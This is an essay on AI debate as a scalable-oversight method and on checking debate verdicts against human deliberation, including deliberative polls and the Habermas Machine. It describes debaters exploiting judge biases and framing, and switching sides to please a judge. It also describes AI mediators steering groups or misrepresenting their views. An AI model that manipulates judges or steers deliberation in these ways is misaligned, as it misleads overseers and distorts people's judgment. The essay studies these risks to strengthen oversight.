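# AI-Mediated Deliberation as a Cheap Check on AI Debate Verdicts, and the Risk of Contamination

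## AI debate on questions of value and the need for a check

AI debate is a procedure for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, picks one. The judge's pick is the verdict. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. On a question of fact, a researcher can compare the verdict with a known answer. On a question of value or judgment, such as whether the voting age should be 16, there is no known answer, so the researcher needs another way to tell whether the verdict was sound. One candidate is to compare it with what people conclude after long deliberation, but that is expensive. AI systems that draft statements for groups or moderate discussions could make deliberation cheap, but they may introduce into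 the check the same errors that affected the debate.

### The debate procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original proposal. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and each aims only to win.

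Irving and colleagues allow both systems to give the same answer, though later experimenters have mostly assigned them opposite ones.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because an equally strong opponent will find and expose any falsehood. The judge can then be much weaker than the debaters. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge started out knowing nothing about passports and never hears most of the arguments for either place, but has to settle only the last point on which the debaters still differ. The line of argument that two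 strong opponents chose to contest stands in for all those they left out.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They model the judge as a fast (polynomial-time) computation. Alone, the judge can solve only problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP. In a debate, the first debater can win if it has an opening statement such that, for every reply, it has a rejoinder, and so on, that leads the judge to accept. With perfect play on both sides, debate lets the judge solve problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of turns. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is limited but never errs. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy, alongside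 one small experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed by revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels visible, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them.

Researchers still take AI debate seriously, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight. However, a weak judge's ability to oversee strong debaters has limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

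### Questions without an answer key

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false using the scientific literature. The judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. Without the labels, the researchers could have reported only that some judges changed their minds.

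The question "should the voting age be 16?" has no such label. Parts of it are factual, such as how many of the youngest voters turn out in Austria, which lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. But a judge who knew every such fact would still have to decide whether working and paying tax at 16 gives people a claim to vote, and how much that claim weighs against doubts about their maturity. If the judge hears both sides and picks "yes", the verdict alone doesn't show whether the reasons for "yes" were better, the judge supports a party that expects to gain from younger voters, or the debater for "yes" was more skilful.

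Irving and colleagues warned that people tend to evaluate arguments by their prior beliefs, and that one could reasonably trust debate to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs while doubting it on complex moral questions. They listed experiments on value judgments as future work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran such an experiment on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with four AI models as debaters and a weaker model as judge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they looked for other signs of what drove the verdicts. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. When the experimenters described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a debater's earlier answers, the debater often switched to the side that such a judge would like. In repeated debates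 on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing.

Carro and colleagues read this last figure as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. They may be right, but the same consistency would appear if the better case won every time, and the two explanations are hard to separate without an answer key. The second speaker's advantage is easier to interpret, since speaking order is not a reason to favor either side. These results come from an AI judge and apply only loosely to people.

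There is evidence that people have a similar weakness. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants answers from an AI model and let them research the answers online. The participants grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A skilful debater can exploit such habits without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. In a debate on the voting age, for example, one side can accurately speak of "schoolchildren" and the other of "young workers".

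### Considered judgment as a reference standard

Medicine has a standard way to evaluate a quick method whose results may be wrong. To evaluate a new blood test for a tumour, for example, researchers give patients both the blood test and a biopsy, then count how often the two agree. The biopsy is slower and more invasive, but pathologists trust it more, so it serves as the reference standard, the best available measure of the right answer. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes studies of test accuracy in these terms. The reference standard need not be perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* notes that diagnostic tests rarely are, and that some conditions have no "gold standard" at all.

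For a question of value, the natural standard for checking a debate verdict is considered judgment, the view a person holds after time, information and exposure to opposing reasons. A judge who has half an hour and two articulate debaters may go with a first impression or with the better speaker. Someone who spends two weekends on the voting age, reads the Austrian figures, and argues with a 17-year-old apprentice and a sceptical teacher has had a chance to notice both influences and correct for them. Citizens' informed view is also arguably the best standard available for the rules of their own elections, because no expert's answer can settle the matter for them. If a debate judge picks "yes" and a panel of similar people, after long deliberation, favours "no" by four to one, that is a good reason to re-examine the debate.

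One objection is that value questions may have no single considered answer. Two people can agree on every fact about 16-year-olds, listen to each other for a month and still disagree about whether they should vote, because one cares more about fairness to young taxpayers and the other about the quality of electoral decisions. A panel's result would then depend mainly on who sat on it. The analogy with medicine is also weaker here, because a tumour exists before the biopsy, whereas deliberation may partly create the opinion that researchers record.

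Debate and the panel check can partly accommodate questions of value that may have no single right answer. In their holiday example, Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and they want the judge to reward this admission if it is justified. A debate on the voting age could likewise end in "no single answer", and a panel that remained evenly split after long deliberation would support that verdict. More generally, the comparison can use the spread of the panel's considered judgments. A split of 80 to 20 against the verdict is informative, but a split of 52 to 48 provides almost no information. Some faults are also detectable even when there is no right answer, such as a verdict that flips because the debaters swapped places.

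The remaining objection is still significant. A panel's considered judgment belongs to a particular population at a particular time. On questions of value, an "error" in a verdict can mean only a departure from that judgment, which is a weaker charge than being wrong. An error in the reference standard is a departure from what the participants would have concluded under good conditions and without undue influence. Readers who think that moral questions have true answers will want more than this, but it is enough to make a check worth having, at least on questions where panels tend to converge.

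### Contamination

Any reference standard can be biased. Suppose the organisers of a panel on lowering the voting age recruit mostly retired people, who lean against it. Anyone who relies on the panel will then misjudge the debate. But the panel's bias is unrelated to the debaters or the judge, so over many questions the panel and the debate will tend to err on different questions, and their disagreements will prompt someone to investigate.

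Contamination is AI influence on the reference standard that makes its errors coincide with those of the debate. Suppose the AI debaters give too much weight to research on adolescent brain development, and the AI system assisting the panel does the same. The judge and the panel both oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, and the researcher counts their agreement as evidence that the debate worked. An ordinary bias in the panel would also have misled the researcher about this debate, but it would have left disagreements to find elsewhere, whereas the shared bias removes the disagreement that would have exposed it.

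Medical statisticians know that a new test can look better than it is when it shares errors with the reference test used to judge it. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the true infections. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the comparison correctly shows that the new test detects 80% of infected people, though it understates the test's accuracy on uninfected people. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Such results are hard to correct afterwards. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly once the test and the reference depended on each other, as one would expect, since the methods were designed assuming independence.

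How contamination could reach a panel depends on what AI systems do there. In human-only deliberation, no AI system writes, summarises, moderates or advises. In AI-mediated deliberation, people still deliberate, but an AI system does part of the work. It may act as a mediator, drafting a group statement (a short text that all members should be able to accept) from the members' opinions, or as a moderator, intervening in a live discussion. It may also rewrite what participants say. Contamination could occur by at least three routes.

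The model that mediates the panel may be the one that debated, or a closely related one. Choosing a model from a different developer is only a partial safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, with no publicly known link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. Both papers used questions with answer keys, and shared errors can't be counted in the same way on a question of value such as the voting age. Still, models that share so many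 mistakes about facts and law are probably not independent on values.

**The AI system changes the participants' views or the recorded text.** A mediator that repeatedly mentions the immaturity of 16-year-olds in its drafts may persuade some members to share that concern. This is steering, meaning a change in the group's decision that the mediator or moderator causes. Alternatively, the members may keep their views while the text misrepresents them, for instance when a divided panel approves a smoothly worded statement that recommends waiting for more evidence. A private ballot at the end would reveal the misleading text but not the steering, because by then the members would sincerely hold the new view.

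**Participants arrive already influenced by AI.** This route needs no AI system at the panel, so it also threatens human-only deliberation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on how far AI can move opinions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win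 cash prizes.

The advantage probably comes from the number of claims AI systems make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the experimenters held them to human message lengths and typing speeds. Under those limits, their lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was giving them false information. An AI debater can use the same advantage on a human judge. An equally matched opponent should offset some of it, but there is no such opponent when a person chats alone with an AI system before joining a panel.

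The effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The shift that AI had produced was down from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of two points from one conversation would rarely decide a panel's conclusion, but people may have many such conversations, and whether the effects accumulate is an open question. The AI systems in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot does not.

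But chatbots may influence opinions even without instructions to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions without any intent to do so. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shifts as subtle. Requests for information are common. Of the roughly 249,000 political messages to AI systems that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified by purpose, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation. A conscientious panel member might make the same kind of request when looking up arguments on the voting age before the first meeting.

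People differ in how open they are to such influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that AI is less persuasive when people see it as politically slanted. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, chatbots that argued from political values seemed to convince moderate and open-minded people most, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched. This is a problem for a deliberative panel because moderate and open-minded members are also the most likely to change their minds during deliberation, and so to determine where the panel ends up.

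Prior influence is contamination only if it pushes in the same direction as the debate. If members have consulted models with different leanings, those influences may partly cancel, and deliberation may weaken some of them by exposing each member to people who heard something else. But if most models lean the same way on the voting age, members will arrive with the same leaning, and there will be less disagreement to correct it.

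## Deliberation run by people: what it yields and what it costs

A panel that deliberates without AI is the obvious reference standard for a debate verdict, since it has no AI mediator to contaminate it. The best-documented method is the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and a few days to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. Unlike a citizens' assembly, which works towards a joint recommendation, a deliberative poll doesn't require its members to agree. The result is the spread of their private answers, which is what a comparison with a debate verdict requires.

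### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a resort near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe this event, America in One Room, and its results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, drew a stratified random sample from its national survey panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered essentially the same questionnaire at about the same times but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

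Many of the invited voters at first thought the offer was a scam, according to The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America*, and NORC called some of them up to four times to persuade them to come. The participants closely resembled registered voters in many respects, but they were more educated. Before weighting, 10% had never attended college, compared with 27% of registered voters.

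Participants received a briefing booklet of about 55 pages on 47 policy proposals that presidential candidates or other policymakers were discussing at the time. It gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal and largely left out party labels. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked it for balance.

The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator, and kept the groups together all weekend. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Members of each group worked through the arguments and agreed on questions for the experts. They chose two per session, according to *My time in America in One Room* (2020), a participant's account in the Times-Republican. Panels of experts who disagreed with each other answered the questions in plenary sessions. Groups could also send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers.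 There were no votes or shows of hands. Before going home, each participant again rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a confidential questionnaire.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. The two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26. On 20, the convergence was statistically significant compared with the control group, whose views hardly changed. The table gives average ratings for six of the proposals.

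| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
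| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 |

Some of these changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties ended up slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, though the change was not significant.

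The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused the changes. It can't rule out a slant in the booklet or in the choice of experts, because every participant read the same booklet and heard from the same pool of experts. Opinion became more sympathetic to immigrants on all five polarised immigration proposals, so a critic could suspect the materials. However, several progressive economic proposals lost support, which would be odd if the materials had a consistent political lean. A researcher who used such a poll to check an AI debate would still want someone other than the developer of the debating AIs to write the booklet.

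Discussion seems to account for most of the effect. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier deliberative polls tested the components separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Giving people a good briefing on the voting age and polling them a week later would be much cheaper, but would probably measure something close to their original opinions.

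### Reliability as a reference standard

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, because members hear more arguments for the popular side and adjust their views to fit in. The deliberative poll addresses both causes. Its balanced materials and random assignment widen the range of arguments, and its confidential questionnaire removes much of the reward for conforming.

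The minimum wage result suggests that the countermeasures worked, at least in this case. Weighting the party averages by the 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans in the analysis gives a mean rating of about 6.3 before the weekend and 4.8 after it. Under Sunstein's law, the mean should have risen. The calculation leaves out independents, and some individual groups may have followed the law even though the overall average fell. But a drift towards the initial majority can't explain a move across the midpoint.

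The changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Relative to the control group, the effect on policy views appears to have disappeared by July.

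Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs people's views while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual company and news. This defence is reasonable, since a juror who has forgotten the evidence a year after the trial may still have reached a sound verdict. But the opinion shifts that AI systems produced in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues also mostly faded within months. If both kinds of change fade, researchers can't use persistence to tell considered judgment from mere influence, and the case for trusting a panel has to rest on its procedure. Because views can shift back, a researcher comparing two panels should also question both at the same interval after deliberation.

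The difference in voting behaviour was more durable. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Some of that gap probably predated the deliberation, because the control group was somewhat more conservative and included more people with no education beyond high school. Fishkin and colleagues allowed for such differences by predicting each participant's vote with a model fitted to the control group. Participants with middling policy scores still chose Biden more often than the model predicted. The researchers explain this as a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident in their own opinions. This may be good for democracy, but a vote a year later is weak evidence of anyone's considered judgment on refugees or the minimum wage.

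A reference standard should also give roughly the same answer when repeated. The direct test would be to convene two random samples on the same questions with the same materials. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the organisers' article in Persuasion, reports that later projects on climate change and democratic reform also reduced polarisation. This is evidence that the parties tend to move closer together under this procedure. Because those panels discussed different questions, it does not show that a second panel would reach the same answer as the first.

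Sampling error gives a lower limit for how much two panels are likely to differ. If 60% of 526 independent people favour a proposal, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. Members of a deliberative poll are not fully independent, since people in the same group hear the same arguments. If the correlation between the final answers of two members of the same group is *r*, a panel split into groups of 13 is only as precise as a sample of 526 / (1 + 12*r*) independent people. For an *r* of 0.05, an illustrative value, that is about 330 people and a margin of just over 5 points. Two such panels could differ by 7 points through chance alone, so a 53 to 47 vote against a debate verdict by one panel is weak evidence that the verdict is wrong.

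### Human moderators

Moderators can also lead groups astray. Those at America in One Room were trained to conceal their own opinions, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is better evidence against open advocacy than against steering that participants would not notice, such as asking only one side a follow-up question.

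In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested by experiment whether moderators can steer a group's decision. In the set-up, described in the working-paper version (Vreeland and Spada 2010), a class of 107 students had to vote on their own writing and exam requirements. They first discussed the options in groups of about five, each with a moderator. The experimenters randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and the rest to make limited interventions in support of a particular option. The interventions had a substantial effect on the vote. The experiment was small and the partisan moderators were acting on instruction, so it doesn't show how much trained moderators steer by accident. It does show that a few remarks from a moderator can change a real decision, and Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups could use this to hijack a deliberation.

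In a large poll, using separate human moderators gives some protection against moderator bias. Suppose each of 40 moderators unintentionally shifts support for a proposal in his or her group, in a random direction and typically by 5 percentage points. Averaged over 40 groups of equal size, the typical shift is 5/√40, or about 0.8 points. If a single AI system moderated all 40 groups and had a consistent bias of 5 points, the panel's result would shift by 5 points. Human moderators can share a bias too, particularly if they all come from the same university or had the same trainer, and then their errors don't cancel. But we have no particular reason to expect their shared bias to match that of the AI systems in the debate, so it is less harmful to the check.

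### Fishkin's trilemma and the cost

Human-run deliberation is expensive for a reason that Fishkin himself identified. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, summarise his trilemma as a conflict between three democratic goals:

- political equality, which means that everyone's voice counts the same;
- inclusion (or participation), which means that as many people as possible take part;
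- deliberation, which means that those who take part think the issue through.

A referendum on the voting age would achieve equality and inclusion, but people could vote without hearing any arguments. An open online forum allows many people to argue, but organised interests and people with better access can dominate it. A deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation but gives up inclusion by admitting only a few hundred people.

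A deliberative poll achieves both equality and deliberation, but each costs money. For equality, the organisers must bring in people who would never have volunteered, which means repeated phone calls, flights and hotel rooms. For deliberation, they need several days of everyone's time and another moderator for every dozen or so participants. These costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of people, so a larger poll is not much cheaper per head.

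A random sample of a few hundred people is enough to check AI debates, but checking many questions is expensive. Helena, the organisation behind America in One Room, raised about $3 million for the event, The New York Times reported. If the organisers spent what they raised, that comes to roughly $5,700 per participant or $64,000 per proposal. At that rate per proposal, checking 100 debate verdicts would cost $6.4 million.

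Even at this price, members had little time for each proposal. The five policy areas had about nine proposals each, so if every area had one 90-minute small-group session, members spent around ten minutes on each proposal. A panel on the voting age alone could discuss it in much more depth, but the whole cost would then be for one question. Citizens' assemblies are closer to that model. One in Petaluma, California, met for five weekends on a disputed land-use issue and cost $450,000, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. Another, in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a city budget of $150,000, but its total value was closer to $500,000 when private support and volunteered staff time were included. Published budgets may therefore understate what a researcher would pay to repeat the exercise without volunteers.

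### Waves in Camden

Waves is a current British attempt to lower the cost of deliberation with software. The think tank Demos leads it, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds it. Camden Council, in London, ran the first trial from September 2025 to March 2026, on adult social care. In the first of four phases, more than 1,200 residents answered an online question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. In the second, 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough's population, deliberated over three online sessions. The wider public then commented on the ideas, and the small group met again to reach final conclusions.

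The project has a budget of €1 million, or about £850,000 as converted in Fitzrovia News' *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions* (2025). The money pays for developing and testing AI-powered methods, as New Local (2025), a partner in the project, explains. mySociety's *Waves* also lists a second full trial in South Staffordshire and support for a further 25 councils. Because the budget covers all this work, dividing it by the 41 deliberators, which gives about €24,000 each, doesn't estimate what a council would pay to repeat the Camden process with finished software.

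The partners describe the technology as AI-powered and say it will help people find areas of consensus and work through trade-offs. On Remesh, one of the platforms involved, participants submit statements and react to those of others, and machine learning groups people with similar opinions. The software did less in the small-group sessions that Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes. Participants met on Zoom and on a platform called PSi, partly by audio alone. A trained facilitator led part of the discussion, and participants ran the rest themselves, with automatic nudges for anyone who had not spoken and frequent reshuffling of the virtual tables.

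When participants ran the discussion themselves, between 83% and 93% of them, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to contribute. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others had hardly spoken. Several participants found these discussions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Demos, which was assessing its own project, concludes that it is not yet clear whether such discussions can do without human facilitators.

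The panel's small size limits its use as a reference standard more than the silences do. With 41 people and a 60 to 40 split, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the panel couldn't distinguish a clear majority from an even split. Camden can partly make up for this by going back to its 1,200 residents, but most of them have answered questions without deliberating.

### Stanford's automated moderator

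Stanford University has gone further in replacing the moderator, with a video platform that lets small groups deliberate without a human one. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software manages the speaking queue and the agenda and nudges people to take part, while participants help with moderation. In a deliberative poll in Japan, the platform performed on par with an earlier in-person poll that used human moderators and covered a very similar topic. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two formats, so other differences between the polls could have hidden a difference between automated and human moderation. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, designed an experiment that compares automated online moderation with human moderation both online and face to face.

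The functions that Gelauff and colleagues list for the Stanford platform do not require a language model to take part in the discussion. An ordinary program can manage a queue, run a clock and track who has spoken. Helena calls the platform "AI-driven" on its page about a 2025 poll in Pennsylvania, *America in One Room*, which could suggest otherwise. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported early experiments with AI that detects a speaker's tone, but such a system would not write arguments. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate the quality of what participants had said, with data from the platform's events.

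Part of the saving from automation therefore requires no AI-written text. Meeting by video removes the need for flights and hotels, and a program that manages turns removes the need to hire and train a moderator for every group. The program can still make some people speak less than others, for instance those who are slow to join a queue. But it does not suggest arguments, whereas a language model that shared the debaters' bias might suggest to every group that adolescent brain development is the decisive consideration on the voting age. The organisers still have to recruit a random sample, prepare a balanced briefing and find experts who disagree, and the participants still have to give up their time.

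## The Habermas Machine: how it drafts group statements and how people rated them

Stanford's software manages the speaking queue while the participants do the arguing. With Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants never talk to each other, and the AI system writes the text they vote on. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. One of the questions was whether to lower the voting age to 16.

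### The procedure

The method copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Groups usually have five members. A session covers three questions and runs as follows:

1. Each member privately rates his or her position on all three questions.
2. For the first question, each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Most people give a position and a reason, in about 65 words.
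3. The AI system reads the opinions and drafts several group statements. Members rate how far they endorse each one and how good its argument is, and then rank them.
4. A count of the rankings picks a winner. Each member reads it and privately writes a critique.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Members rate and rank these too.
6. Members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.
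7. After repeating steps 2 to 6 for the other two questions, members rate their positions again.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They saw one another's views only as far as those views survived in the drafts.

### Two models and their training

The system consists of two language models. One writes candidate statements, and the other, called a reward model, predicts how much each group member would like them. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the reward model has 1.4 billion.

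The developers trained the drafting model largely on statements that its earlier versions had written and participants had rated highly. The training data came from 578 groups, which discussed 1,630 questions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, describes three rounds of training. In each round, new participants rated the latest model's statements, and the developers trained the model on those that scored above 5 out of 7 for quality.

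The reward model takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and scores the statement. The developers trained it by splitting participants' real rankings into pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. If a member's predicted scores for two statements are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that the member prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The model's only information about the member is the written opinion, which is about 65 words long.

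Chinchilla is several generations behind the models of 2026. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the reward model relatively small and dated, but it predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task. This is evidence that training on people's actual rankings helps. It doesn't show that an old model is better than a new one with the same training. According to the Science study, a larger trained model should improve the results.

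Because Chinchilla is an older model, it is unlikely to be the one debating today, which is an incidental advantage for a check on AI debate. Anyone who rebuilt the system now would probably start from a current model and could lose this advantage.

### The election

For each statement the members see, the drafting model writes 16 candidates. The reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked ballots, picks one. The system repeats this to produce four statements, which the members then rank themselves. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the voting happens on two levels. The members see four of the 64 drafts, and the system eliminates the other 60 using predictions of their preferences.

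The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs. Suppose five members consider three statements on the voting age. Statement A says to lower it to 16 now. Statement B says to keep it at 18 for now but let 16-year-olds vote in local elections as a trial. Statement C says to keep it at 18.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
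| One | B | A | C |

B beats A by 3 to 2, because the two members who put C first also prefer B to A. B beats C by 3 to 2, because the two who put A first also prefer B to C. B therefore wins, although only one member put it first. If the system had counted only first choices, A and C would have tied and B would have come last. When no statement beats every rival, the method uses chains of pairwise wins, in which one statement beats a second that beats a third, and rates each chain by its narrowest win.

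This election selects for acceptability, which is a reasonable aim for a group that has to act together but is different from considered judgment. An AI debate on whether the voting age should be 16 ends in "yes" or "no", and statement B is neither. A researcher checking a verdict of "yes" would learn more from the losing statements, because the same ballots show that A beats C by 3 to 2. The members' private position ratings would be more useful still, since they don't depend on which statements the system drafted.

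Members may also endorse a statement they don't fully agree with. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people do so because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". High endorsement of statement B could therefore come from a group whose members still disagree about the voting age as much as at the start.

The winning statement may not even be acceptable to everyone in the group. If three members slightly prefer statement X to statement Y and the other two find X insulting, X still wins by 3 to 2, because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is the wrong tool for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override a minority. The developers chose it partly because near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts. But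 Chooi and colleagues show that, because of this same property, if a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins when a slight majority prefers it.

Their alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea from voting theory that gives every coalition veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large enough share of the alternatives to it, and larger coalitions need a smaller share. For example, two members out of five make up 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer the same set of more than 60% of the alternatives, which is at least ten when there are 16 candidates.

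In tests on simulated voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that the veto would have ruled out by a wide margin. Statements that a language model wrote specifically as common ground did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the voters' preferences, so these tests show that the Schulze method can fail a minority, but they don't measure how often it fails minorities among real voters.

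The evidence from real groups is more reassuring. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and estimated how much weight minority opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. These are averages, so they don't rule out unfair treatment of the minority in a particular group.

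### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly assigned one person in each group to be the mediator. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the AI system and one from the mediator. They preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and groups gave an estimate of 57.5% for the AI system (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%). Participants also endorsed the AI statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

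The mediators were amateurs from the same pool as the other participants. The explainer *Habermas Machine* calls them untrained, whereas Tessler and colleagues say they trained them to write group statements. Both descriptions fit, because the mediators received instructions for the task but had no professional background in it. They could raise their base pay by about half by writing statements that their groups preferred, and they came fairly close to the machine. A professional mediator might have matched or beaten it, though probably not in speed, since the machine needed seconds and the amateurs several minutes. The experiment had no critique phase, so it compared only first drafts.

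The AI statements were also longer than the human mediators' statements, at about 126 words compared with 105, even though the researchers had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and their ratings of endorsement and quality, but participants still endorsed the AI statements more after the researchers controlled for length.

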